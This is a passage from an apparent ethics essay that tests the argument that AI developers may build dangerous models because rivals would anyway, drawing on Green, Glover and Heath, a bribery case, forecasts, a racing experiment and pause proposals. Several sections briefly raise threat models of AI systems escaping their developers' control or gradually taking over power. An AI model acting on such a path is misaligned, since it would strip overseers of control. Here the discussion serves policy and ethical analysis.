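Conditions 3 and 4 cover more than direct effects. Green also asks what would happen if people knew about the conduct and treated it as a rule anyone could follow. A manager who secretly falsifies a safety certificate may influence nobody, but he still has to consider what would happen if every manager in his position knew this was allowed. Green thinks earlier philosophers partly missed this point. Kurt Baier argued that if others will cause the harm anyway, "there is no reason why I should make a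 sacrifice", unless the group's morality, customs or laws already forbid the conduct. Green objects that this leaves out conduct that no rule forbids yet but that a society could not openly accept. New technologies often make such conduct possible.

Green thinks of condition 5 as the "Judenrat condition", after the councils of Jewish leaders in German-occupied areas during the Holocaust. Council members frequently argued that they had to cooperate in terrible crimes because otherwise the Germans would take direct control and the Jewish population would suffer even more. Green considers the moral logic of this argument valid but says it usually turned out to be factually mistaken. A person can therefore reason correctly from condition 5 and still help cause a disaster, because the argument depends on a prediction about what someone more dangerous would otherwise do.

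### What other people's conduct adds

In *Green and Everybody's Doing It*, the philosopher Richard De George (1991) responded that people don't usually accept "everybody's doing it" as a justification for an otherwise immoral act. Children try it on their parents without success, and business people try it when they pay bribes in countries where bribery is common. De George adds that when Abraham asked God to spare Sodom and Gomorrah if ten just men lived there, he never suggested that anyone was just for doing what everyone else did.

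This raises a difficulty for Green. If an act is wrong, it is hard to see how more people doing it could make it right. If the act is right because it prevents a greater harm, preventing that harm seems to justify it, and the number of people who do it seems irrelevant.

The popularity of a practice is never enough to meet Green's conditions, but other people's conduct can change what one person's refusal would achieve. For example, driving at the speed limit is safe when everyone does it but may be dangerous when everyone else is speeding. In his reply, *Everyone's Doing It* (1991), Green refers to his work on Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could will as universal laws. Green takes the comparison with lawmaking literally. Lawmakers can write an exception for people whose competitors ignore a rule, but they must let everyone in that position use it, which may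 destroy the rule.

De George's examples still show that the simplest versions of the excuse fail. A company that defends a bribe only by saying that bribes are customary has not claimed that paying it would prevent any harm. The race argument goes further, because premise 2 is that the outcome would be worse if others led.

### Being replaceable

People often defend taking a job by saying that someone else will take it if they don't. Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, considers a scientist offered work on chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he refuses. Glover notes that a hired killer or a police torturer could say the same. Few people would take this argument seriously from a torturer, but anyone who judges acts by their consequences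 may struggle to explain what is wrong with it.

Glover's main answer is that the scientist has compared too few of the consequences of taking and refusing the job. Even if the weapons work goes ahead either way, the scientist could do something more useful with his time, while the person hired in his place might not have done so. Refusing on principle may also slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues, whereas candidates who failed to get the job would only complain about the shortage of work. If he refuses, he could also campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. He might instead plan to take the job and work as slowly as he can without being fired, but Glover warns that constant deceit in one part of life tends to spread to the others.

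These considerations don't always settle the matter. Glover imagines a scientist with little influence, a large family to support and almost no chance of other work. For him, accepting the job might have better consequences overall. Being replaceable therefore removes only one reason for refusing, the harm that will happen anyway.

An AI company is also less replaceable than Glover's scientist. The weapons laboratory has one vacancy, which another applicant would fill if the scientist turned it down. A company that starts training powerful models adds one more developer, because its rivals continue. It may eventually draw customers, researchers and money away from them, but it has to show this, whereas the scientist only has to show that there were other applicants.

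A company might reply that it is only one of many and adds too little to the danger to matter. Glover answers this with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village of 100 people. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch. They later feel guilty, so on the second raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. Each bowl holds 100 beans, so the villagers go just as hungry, though none of them would notice the loss of one bean. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

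Glover treats elections differently, because one vote usually doesn't change who wins. A catastrophe is like an election, and unlike the beans, in that it either happens or doesn't. But nobody knows how much haste would be enough to cause one, so each company that adds to the haste adds to the chance of a catastrophe, even if its share is small.

Some people think the difference a person makes is not the only thing that matters. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn said in his Nobel lecture that a courageous person refuses to take part in the lie, which may "dominate the world, but not through me". Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, observes that people naturally read this remark as dividing morality into two parts, one about the difference a person makes to the world and the other about what a person takes part in. Under the second part, it is no defense that someone else would have done the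 same thing, so a hired killer is still a killer even if another would have taken the job.

Glover thinks that people who follow Solzhenitsyn may be keeping their own hands clean while others suffer for it. He discusses a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams in which soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives in a South American town, but offer to free 19 if a visiting foreigner shoots one. Williams thought it was not obvious that the visitor should accept. Glover would admire a man who couldn't bring himself to shoot, but would think less of one who explained that he had refused to save the 19 in order to protect his integrity. In a later essay, Williams discussed this charge of self-indulgence and argued that people who follow utilitarian reasoning can be self-indulgent too.

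Green disagrees with both. He says Williams overlooked what accepting such an offer would teach people who want to use others to commit violence, and that Glover counted the actual effects of conduct but neglected its effect as a public rule. Green's point is strongest where the same threat could come again, and weaker in an isolated town where 19 people will certainly die if the visitor refuses and the effect on future murderers is a guess.

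If premises 1 to 4 are true, a developer can make Glover's point against its critics. By refusing to build, it would avoid taking part in something dangerous, but everyone else would face a greater risk. A critic who accepts the premises and still wants the developer to stay out has to explain why avoiding participation justifies the added risk to others.

### Competition as an excuse

Heath takes a position between Green and people who dismiss every such defense. He grants that each technique of neutralization, including the appeal to competition, is sometimes a legitimate excuse, but he thinks competition can never justify harmful conduct.

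Heath compares business to sport. An athlete whose rivals all take banned drugs must either take them or lose. If he takes them, people may blame him less than they would blame the first athlete to cheat, but he is still cheating, and the authorities still have good reason to stop him.

According to Contexts' *Defensive Doping*, the bioethicist Kenneth Kirkwood rejects the claim that doping to keep up with rivals restores fair competition. Athletes take different drugs and respond to them differently, so universal doping doesn't give them all the same chance. A company that copies its rivals' shortcuts can make a similar mistake if it assumes it is only restoring the balance. If two companies both shorten their safety tests, their market shares may stay the same while their products become more dangerous.

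Doping also differs from the AI race in who gets hurt. An athlete who takes drugs mainly endangers himself and puts pressure on other athletes, all of whom chose to compete. In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, Heath distinguishes market transactions, where people compete, from transactions inside a firm, where they cooperate, and criticizes business ethicists for applying one moral code to both. A shop that wins customers from another by charging less harms its rival but has nothing to excuse. An AI company can say the same about the rivals it outsells, but not about the people who would die in a catastrophe, most of whom aren't competing with it.

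Green and Heath disagree less than they seem to. When a person meets condition 5, competition explains why someone worse would otherwise act, but the person's conduct is justified because it prevents the greater harm. Heath can accept that and still deny that competition justifies anything. They disagree more clearly about condition 1. On Green's view, a company that harms others slightly to save itself may be justified, while Heath would say at most that it deserves less blame.

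Even when managers cite competition only as an excuse for misconduct, the excuse may be true less often than they say. The sociologist Marshall Clinard interviewed retired middle managers from large American companies, and only one in nine thought that rivals' unethical practices were a significant cause of misconduct. The interviewees tended to blame their own top executives more. Heath uses this finding to question how much misconduct competition explains. The finding has limits. A middle manager who blames his superiors is also denying responsibility, and what was true of large companies in general might not be true of a few AI developers who watch one another closely. But it is a reason to ask an executive who blames competition what pressure the company was under and who inside it chose the response.

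### A bribe to win a contract

Suppose a firm that builds water-treatment plants is bidding for a public contract abroad. An official asks for a $200,000 bribe, and the firm knows that its competitors will pay.

The firm probably meets condition 4, because its refusal alone won't stop the others from paying. Whether it meets condition 1 depends on its finances. A large firm would lose one contract among many and could look for work elsewhere. A small firm that would have to close has a better claim, provided it has looked for other customers and complained to a more senior official.

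Both firms may not meet condition 2. Local taxpayers will probably pay for the bribe through a higher price for the plant, and officials who choose builders by the size of their bribes will sometimes choose bad builders. If these harms are greater than what the firm would lose by refusing to pay, that loss can't justify the bribe.

Condition 3 is even harder to meet. A firm that pays shows the official that his demands work, and he will probably make them again. If everyone knew that firms could pay whenever their competitors did, officials would only need to get one firm to pay. Green also gives prudential reasons to refuse. Refusing may protect the firm from later extortion, and paying could damage its policies and its standing at home.

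In the ordinary case the firm fails condition 5 too, because the town will get a plant whoever wins. But suppose the only other bidder builds plants that leave dangerous bacteria in the water. Refusing could then make people ill, which is a serious reason to pay. The firm would still have to show that it couldn't prevent the illness another way, perhaps by publishing test results from its competitor's plants. Condition 3 would still count against paying, though perhaps not enough to outweigh people's lives. Griffiths and Crisp examined four cases of attempted bribery and similarly conclude that a business leader might sometimes be right to pay.

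### A more dangerous model

Now suppose an AI developer is deciding whether to train a model it expects to be much more dangerous than its current one. It believes a rival will train a similar model within months.

| Green's condition | Does the developer meet it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refraining unavoidably harms us | Perhaps | Whether it could survive by selling its existing models or doing other work |
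| 2. Joining in harms others no more than refraining harms us | No | Nothing in dispute, if the model could cause a catastrophe |
| 3. Joining in doesn't encourage others | Probably not | How strongly rivals respond, and who else could claim the same permission |
| 4. Refraining wouldn't lead others to refrain | Disputed | Whether rivals would slow down too, alone or by agreement |
| 5. Refraining unavoidably leads to greater harm to others | Disputed | Premises 1 to 4 of the race argument |

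Under condition 2, the developer can't justify training the model by saying it would otherwise go out of business, even if that is true. Suppose, to use an invented number, that training the model adds a one in a thousand chance that everyone dies. With about eight billion people alive, that is an average of eight million deaths. Bankruptcy would be hard on the company's employees and investors, but the harm wouldn't be comparable.

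The developer therefore has to rely on condition 5, and the race argument is a version of it. Premises 1 to 3 claim that refraining leads to greater harm, and premise 4 adds that it does so "unavoidably". So someone who accepts Green's conditions can't reject the race argument on the basis of its form and has to look at the facts.

The Jewish councils show how badly such reasoning can go wrong, but their case resembles that of AI developers only in the form of the argument. Council members had not chosen their position and lived under a regime that could kill them and their families, whereas AI developers chose their business and can leave it. The developers therefore have much less of an excuse if their prediction turns out to be wrong, though this difference doesn't make the prediction less likely to be right.

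Condition 3 raises two problems for the developer. The first is that its new model may lead rivals to hurry, and how much of the pressure companies cite comes from racing itself is a factual question. The second is the public rule. The developer is in effect claiming that a company may train a dangerous model if it expects to be more careful than whoever would otherwise lead. If five companies each believe this about themselves, all five may go ahead, though at most one of them is the most careful.

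The developer could answer that the other four will go ahead whatever rule it follows. Glover gives a similar reason for distrusting tests that ask "what if everyone did that?". A country in a nuclear standoff that used such a test, ignoring how other countries would respond, might disarm, and another country might then destroy it. The developer's reply is fair if it really can't influence its rivals. But it could also accept a narrower rule that lets a company go ahead only if independent assessors agree it is more careful than its rivals. Fewer companies would qualify, and a developer that is confident about its own care should have little objection.

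Under Green's conditions, the developer's own interests do not justify its conduct. Preventing a worse outcome may justify it, if the evidence for condition 5 is strong enough to outweigh the encouragement the developer gives to others. If that justification also fails, the developer can still ask to be excused because of the competition. An engineer who would lose her income and her right to stay in the country if she resigned has a better claim to this excuse than a founder who would remain rich.

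### The size of the harm and the lack of consent

Under condition 5, a larger possible catastrophe strengthens both the case for going ahead and the case against it, because the catastrophe could happen whether or not the developer trains the model. Suppose the developer estimates that the chance that everyone dies is 25 percent if it refrains and 24 percent if it trains the model. If it is right, training saves an average of 80 million lives, which is a very strong reason to go ahead. But if the true figure with training is 26 percent, going ahead causes an average of 80 million more deaths. Nobody can estimate such risks to within a percentage point or two, so a developer that expects only a small improvement can't know whether it is making things better or worse.

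Critics can't measure the effect of refraining that precisely either. People who think it is worse to cause a harm than to allow one can break the tie in favor of refraining. Glover would not accept that solution because he doubts that the distinction matters morally. Another reason for caution is that a developer that waits can often train the model later, whereas nobody can undo a catastrophe. This reason is weaker if a rival could use the delay to gain a permanent lead.

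Greater harm also weakens an excuse. Under English law, duress is a defense to many crimes but not to murder, even if the killer was threatened with death. The defense is also generally unavailable to people who voluntarily joined violent criminals and should have expected threats from them. AI executives are not criminals and do not face death threats, but similar reasoning applies. Competitive pressure that would excuse a late delivery can't excuse much when everyone could die, and it excuses even less when the company joined the competition knowing what it would be like.

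The AI race differs from some of the philosophers' examples in whether the people at risk consent. In Williams's story, the captives are the people at risk, and they beg the visitor to accept the soldiers' offer and shoot. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill have never agreed to let anyone build the technology.

A developer might say that the people affected would agree if they understood the choice, since anyone would prefer a smaller risk to a larger one. That is plausible if those are the only two options, but people might prefer a third, such as a government stopping both the developer and its rival. The developer can rule out that option only by showing that premise 4 is true.

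Doctors sometimes operate on an unconscious patient without consent because waiting would be fatal. They would have no such defense if the patient were awake and they didn't ask. Most of the public can't follow every technical question about AI, but they can vote, and legislatures can decide on their behalf which risks a company may take. So if premises 1 to 4 are true and there is no time to ask, lack of consent doesn't show that building is wrong. If there is time, a developer that relies on condition 5 should put the decision to a public authority and accept its answer, even if it is no.

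## Whether the factual premises of the AI race argument hold

A public authority deciding whether a company may train a dangerous model would need to judge premises 1 to 4 for itself. It could draw on a good deal of public evidence, though much of it comes from people who run AI companies or who want the race to slow down.

### Premise 1: others will build it soon whatever we do

Whether others would build AI anyway if "we" stopped depends on who "we" are. The premise is hard to deny for a single American company. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are a few months apart, so if one stopped, another would soon release something comparable. He has an interest in saying so, but the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress and wants a pause, also thinks the American lead over China is short.

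For all the American companies together, the premise is weaker. On Amodei's figures, they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers, but if the Americans stopped, the Chinese might take longer than that to get where the Americans would have been. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that it may be easier to catch up with the frontier than to push it forward. A follower can train its model on the answers of the leader's model, or steal that model. They think no AI company could yet prevent a determined government from stealing its model. If the Americans stopped, Chinese developers would have no newer American models to copy and might slow down.

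The premise is false when applied to all developers together, because there are no other developers. This matters because people in the industry now ask for rules that would cover everyone. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They concluded that the US government should support an international effort to develop ways of slowing everyone at once.

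Forecasters disagree about the "soon" in premise 1. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, the combined estimate gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the dates in such estimates have since moved earlier quickly. The AI Futures Project's median date for AI that could do nearly all white-collar work is July 2027. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the project's model by assuming that AI improves more slowly at judging which research results will hold up in real use, and got February 2029. Either date is soon enough for premise 1.

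### What a six-week delay changes

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He said Anthropic would use the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain the model. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" for such a close race.

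The next day, Lifland (2026) gave the AI Futures Project's estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*: the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The estimate is for a delay to one training run while the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Its researchers can spend the six weeks running experiments on existing models, so they lose much less than six weeks of progress. The figure is therefore little help in predicting what would happen if Anthropic stopped its research or closed. It is the wrong number for a defender of the race argument to use to show that rivals would reach the same point anyway, since it is small at least partly because Anthropic keeps working.

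It supports the claim that one firm's pause of this kind changes little, but it doesn't follow that the firm should go faster. If starting a training run six weeks late moves the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a few days, starting it six weeks early presumably does about the same, so the company would gain little by hurrying. Changing that date was also not the main reason for the delay. Six weeks of work on security could prevent a theft even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day.

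A small effect from one firm also doesn't imply a small effect from all of them together. During a drought, one household that turns off its sprinkler barely affects the reservoir. That is no reason to water more, and a ban on sprinklers might still save the reservoir. Lifland himself wants governments to pause AI research as soon as possible.

The same forecasters expect more from a waiting period. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model to calculate how much waiting would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable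 than people). They got 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment.

Both waits are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might give. All these figures depend on one group's assumptions, and when ronbodkin changed one of them, a milestone moved by more than a year and a half. The comparison between the measures is probably more reliable than any of the figures.

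### Premise 2: the outcome is worse if they lead

People who defend this premise usually have one of two rivals in mind, a careless company or an authoritarian government.

Amodei argues that it matters a great deal which company leads, because how dangerous AI turns out to be depends largely on its developers' decisions. A developer's safeguards determine whether criminals can use its model to make a biological weapon. The risk of people losing control of the model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can see what it is doing, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

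Who wins the race matters less if the rivals are about as careful. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, by the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), reports that in September, within a day of Amodei's call to slow down, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI again echoed Amodei's call for guardrails when he announced the training delay. Agreeing in public is easy, so this doesn't show that the companies are equally safe. But a developer who says its American rivals are much more dangerous needs to point to something they do differently.

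The argument about governments is more dramatic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, wrote that in the race "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and feared that a dictatorship could use it to make its rule permanent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote his writing as the clearest statement of the view they oppose, and note that Sam Altman shares Amodei's view that democracies should win the race.

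The fear of losing the AI race depends on the leader being able to dominate everyone else, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt. Very advanced AI might defeat a country that had only today's AI, but a country one generation behind might still defend itself. To dominate, a leader might need to be fifteen generations ahead, and a rival could prevent such a lead by copying the leader's models, stealing them or sabotaging its data centers.

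So the evidence that supports premise 1 tends to weaken premise 2. If rivals are always a few months behind and can easily catch up, being first brings less power, and it matters less who is first.

Defenders reply that once AI does most AI research, progress could become so fast that a lead of a few months turns into an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this could happen but answer that such rapid progress also makes the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case no government dominates anyone. Neither side can settle this with evidence from today's models. If the defenders are right, premises 1 and 2 can both be true, and the race is more dangerous than either premise suggests.

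Premise 2 also assumes that the Chinese government is trying to win the same race. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that it is. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. The year before, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and that many developers still published their models for anyone to download.

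This evidence has limits. A government that was racing might keep quiet about it, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not "yet" appear bent on superintelligence. They also cite an NBC report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to discuss the idea. Chinese companies can stay 6 to 12 months behind the Americans for ordinary commercial reasons, whatever Beijing intends. The evidence is therefore more relevant to the fear that a government wants to dominate the world than to the fear that somebody else will build a dangerous model.

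Critics also question the American side of the comparison. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator inside the United States. They add that the Trump administration has announced it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. Most people in a democracy would still prefer its government to lead. But how strongly they prefer this matters, because a developer is asking them to accept a risk of catastrophe in exchange. If nobody can control such a system, the public gains nothing from having the better government build it.

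### Premise 3: our taking part improves the outcome

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careful company leaves the technology to others. If the company enters, it has a 30 percent chance of leading, and the risk is 10 percent when it leads. Leaving aside any effect on the other developers, its entry lowers the average risk to 17 percent (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17). But its entry also speeds up development and puts pressure on the others, so it helps only if these effects raise the total risk by less than 3 percentage points.

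As in the simpler model earlier, this margin depends on the company's chance of leading and how much difference its care makes, so it shrinks quickly if the company overrates either one.

| Chance that the entrant leads | Risk when it leads | Average risk before added pressure | Added risk that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 17% | 3 points |
| 30% | 16% | 18.8% | 1.2 points |
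| 10% | 10% | 19% | 1 point |
| 60% | 10% | 14% | 6 points |

The first column assumes that the entrant takes the lead from someone more dangerous. If half of its wins would be over an equally careful company, the margin in the first row falls to 1.5 points.

The table leaves out Amodei's claim that Anthropic makes other companies safer even when it doesn't win. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies "become much more interested" after a few people do. Suppose this lowers the risk under the other companies from 20 percent to 18. The average risk is then 15.6 percent, and the entrant can add up to 4.4 points before it does harm. That would be a substantial improvement, but the evidence for it is mostly Amodei's own account, and he also thinks competition drives a race to the bottom.

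Nobody has measured how much risk one more company adds, but there are several arguments that a race adds a lot. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests that show when a system has become too dangerous. Those tests are of little use if the developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop when its system fails one.

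They add that laws, treaties and institutions take time to change, and that technical progress does not speed up legislatures. This matters because only one of the five kinds of catastrophe they list comes mainly from AI that disobeys its makers. The others include deliberate misuse, a war started to stop a rival's project, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems that each do what they are told. A careful company could therefore solve the technical problem of making AI obey without preventing the other four.

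Rendall and colleagues list three dangers of a race between the United States and China. The United States could lose. The race could start a war, because neither side can count the other's AI capabilities the way it counts missiles, and each might fear a sudden defeat. Or both sides could lose control of what they build. Rendall and colleagues are especially critical of Aschenbrenner's argument that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", meaning that the leader could give up part of its lead to work on safety when the dangerous moment came. This would work only if China let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and if the American government wanted to use its lead that way.

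Both papers are about countries that put speed first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as acting primarily to develop AI faster than others, and Amodei says Anthropic does not do this. A company that joins a crowded market and asks for limits on the speed of development presumably adds less risk than a government program modeled on the Manhattan Project. The papers show how haste could be dangerous, but they don't establish whether one company's part in it adds more than 3 percentage points of risk.

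### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether haste spreads from one competitor to another. Participants recruited online played in pairs as rival companies, each choosing between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved a player forward one step. Unsafe development moved a player forward one and a half steps and immediately earned more, whatever the rival did. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

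The player who had gone further won a prize, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the number of times the player had chosen unsafe development, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game.

The analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that a player's general taste for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns, so their main findings are exploratory and need testing in a new experiment.

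The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. After a rival chose unsafe development, the odds that a player would do so too were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on which other factors the researchers included. For a player who would otherwise choose unsafe development half the time, that raises the chance to about 65 to 70 percent. The statistical model the researchers had planned in advance gave a smaller effect, which fell just short of statistical significance.

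The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one analysis (p = 0.048). In a similar analysis that left out players' first choices, the effect was smaller and could more easily have been due to chance (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development themselves, those who were ahead were, if anything, a little more likely to choose it again.

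These results partly support both sides of the argument about premise 3. If people copy unsafe choices, a company that joins the race and rushes will make the others rush too. But players also chose unsafe development less often after a rival had played safely, so a visibly careful company might make the others more careful, roughly as Amodei claims. If the weaker finding is real, a careful company that pulls ahead could still frighten those behind it into taking more risks.

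Players in the game risked only their own winnings, while an AI developer also endangers people who have no part in the competition. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have behaved without one. The researchers also warn against reading the associations as cause and effect, because each choice depended on what had happened earlier in the game.

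### The self-fulfilling problem

Each company that acts on the race argument gives its rivals more reason to believe premise 1. A company enters because others are building. The others see a well-funded new competitor and speed up, and the company can then cite their faster pace as proof that it was right to enter. Green's third condition, that joining in must not encourage others, rules out this kind of justification.

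A bank run has the same structure. A depositor who expects everyone else to withdraw their money has good reason to withdraw hers too. If enough depositors think like her, a healthy bank fails, and their prediction comes true only because they made it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country that races can convince a rival both that it must race to avoid being dominated and that neither side will ever agree to hold back. They illustrate this with a payoff table for two countries, which they revise three times as they add considerations. The numbers below stand for how good each outcome is for the country choosing.

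| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the first two rows, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side follows its own interest and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the third row, racing is never worse than holding back. The last row is the only one in which a country does better by holding back when its rival also holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but each may settle for a hare if he doubts that the other will stay.

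In a stag hunt, the right choice depends on the probability, *q*, that the rival will hold back. With the numbers in the last row, holding back is worth 5*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. Holding back is therefore better if *q* is greater than one third. The exact threshold means little, because the numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes. But anything a country does to convince its rival that it will race lowers *q* for both, and can make racing the better choice for two countries that would each have preferred to hold back.

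The case against racing depends mostly on the last revision, which assumes that cooperation is possible and valuable. A supporter of racing can accept every danger in the second row and still favor racing. Premise 1 claims that the rival will race no matter what. The authors decline to say whether a country should race in that case, though they think no rival is that determined. They also mention that human extinction may be worse than a rival's victory. If so, "both race" could be worse than "hold back alone", in which case a country would be wrong to race even against a rival that would never stop.

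A company that joins the race late can also answer the self-fulfilling problem by saying that the pressure already exists and that it adds little. This may be true of each company when it joins, just as it is true of each depositor in a bank run. Depositors stopped running on banks mainly because governments began to insure their money, so nobody had to guess what the others would do. Premise 4 concerns whether anyone could give AI developers a similar assurance.

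### Premise 4: no less dangerous course would do as well

Governments could agree to slow down together. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan, published by the AI Futures Project in July, to delay superintelligence until 2040. In Lifland's version, the United States would first pause AI research, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed because China was set on racing, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing. Defending Premise 4 therefore requires comparing racing with trying to negotiate first, which is harder to dismiss than trusting China to stop. However, failed talks could use up most of a lead of only 6 to 12 months.

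The evidence is mixed on Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that rivals cooperated during the Cold War. Training the most powerful models still takes huge data centers, which inspectors can find more easily than a hidden laboratory. But inspectors might also learn a country's secrets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also admit that there are few concrete proposals for punishing a country that cheats. Rendall and colleagues add that as methods improve, developers will eventually need much less hardware, so any agreement that depends on watching data centers will get harder to enforce.

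The politics are also unclear. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet in September his administration took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. A hotline is far from a treaty, but it suggests that the two governments have not ruled out all cooperation.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang would rely on threats instead of agreements. They have proposed that each country be ready to sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but if cyberattacks stopped working, countries might have to threaten missile strikes on data centers. Their plan isn't obviously less dangerous than a race.

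The United States could also slow its own companies without waiting for China. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models and to require the waiting period described above. If Gould and Bostock are right that a 60-day wait would set companies back about four months, the United States could impose one and still be ahead of China, by Amodei's figures. A month's lead may be worth more when AI is speeding up research, so losing four months could matter more than it seems. Still, the calculation suggests that the whole industry could take a less dangerous course than full speed without giving up the lead.

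OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They would not train models that predict better than the limit until they could monitor AI behavior well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but less than other proposals, partly because developers could cheat by building a model that scores badly on this measure but is still very capable. They object to the proposal's design, and nobody in the exchange says common limits are impossible.

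A single company can't impose any of these measures, so it may say that premise 4 is true for it. But it could still choose, for example, to stay some way behind the leaders. Amodei concedes in a footnote that his Race to the Top "still works to some extent" for a company that isn't leading, only less powerfully. A follower would speed up the race less and could still set an example, though with less influence and probably less money.

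The company could instead do safety research without training the most powerful models. The usual objection is that researchers need those models to study how advanced AI misbehaves and to help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly accept this for technical research, but not for work on laws, treaties and other social protections.

Even technical researchers need access to a powerful model more than they need to work for the company that trained it. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get roughly the same access as employees, and Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to admit them. If that happens, researchers could study the most dangerous models without building another one. For now, outsiders need a developer's permission, so a company that builds its own models has an advantage in research. To defend premise 4, the company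 would have to show that this advantage outweighs the danger its own models add.

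## Whether the speaker acts as the argument requires

AI companies ask the public to take their word for much of premises 3 and 4, including how careful they are and whether following behind is a viable option for them. Outsiders can't check all of this, but they can watch what a company does. If a landlord says he has to raise the rent because the property tax went up, his tenants can see whether he lowers the rent when the tax comes down and whether he signs their petition to cut the tax.

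Someone who builds dangerous AI because of the race argument also has reason to act differently from someone who would have built it anyway. These differences suggest six tests.

| Test | Someone guided by the argument | Someone sheltering behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the conduct change when the facts change? | Slows down or stops if rivals drop out | Finds another reason to carry on |
| Does the speaker support binding rules that would restrain rivals too? | Asks for them and accepts being bound | Praises rules in general and opposes each actual bill |
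| Does the speaker accept costs? | Gives up money or part of a lead | Is careful only when care is cheap |
| Did the reason come before the decision? | Gave it beforehand | Found it once critics objected |
| Does the speaker take no more risk than the argument covers? | Takes only the risks needed to keep someone worse from leading | Uses the argument to cover ordinary haste |
| Would the speaker accept the argument from a rival? | Yes, if the facts were the same | Makes an exception for itself |

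These tests help a listener decide how far to trust a speaker about things she can't check, and predict what the speaker will do if allowed to go ahead. They don't show whether the argument is sound. A doctor who smokes can be right that smoking causes cancer, and a company that races for money may be right that a worse company would otherwise lead.

### Rotblat and the German bomb

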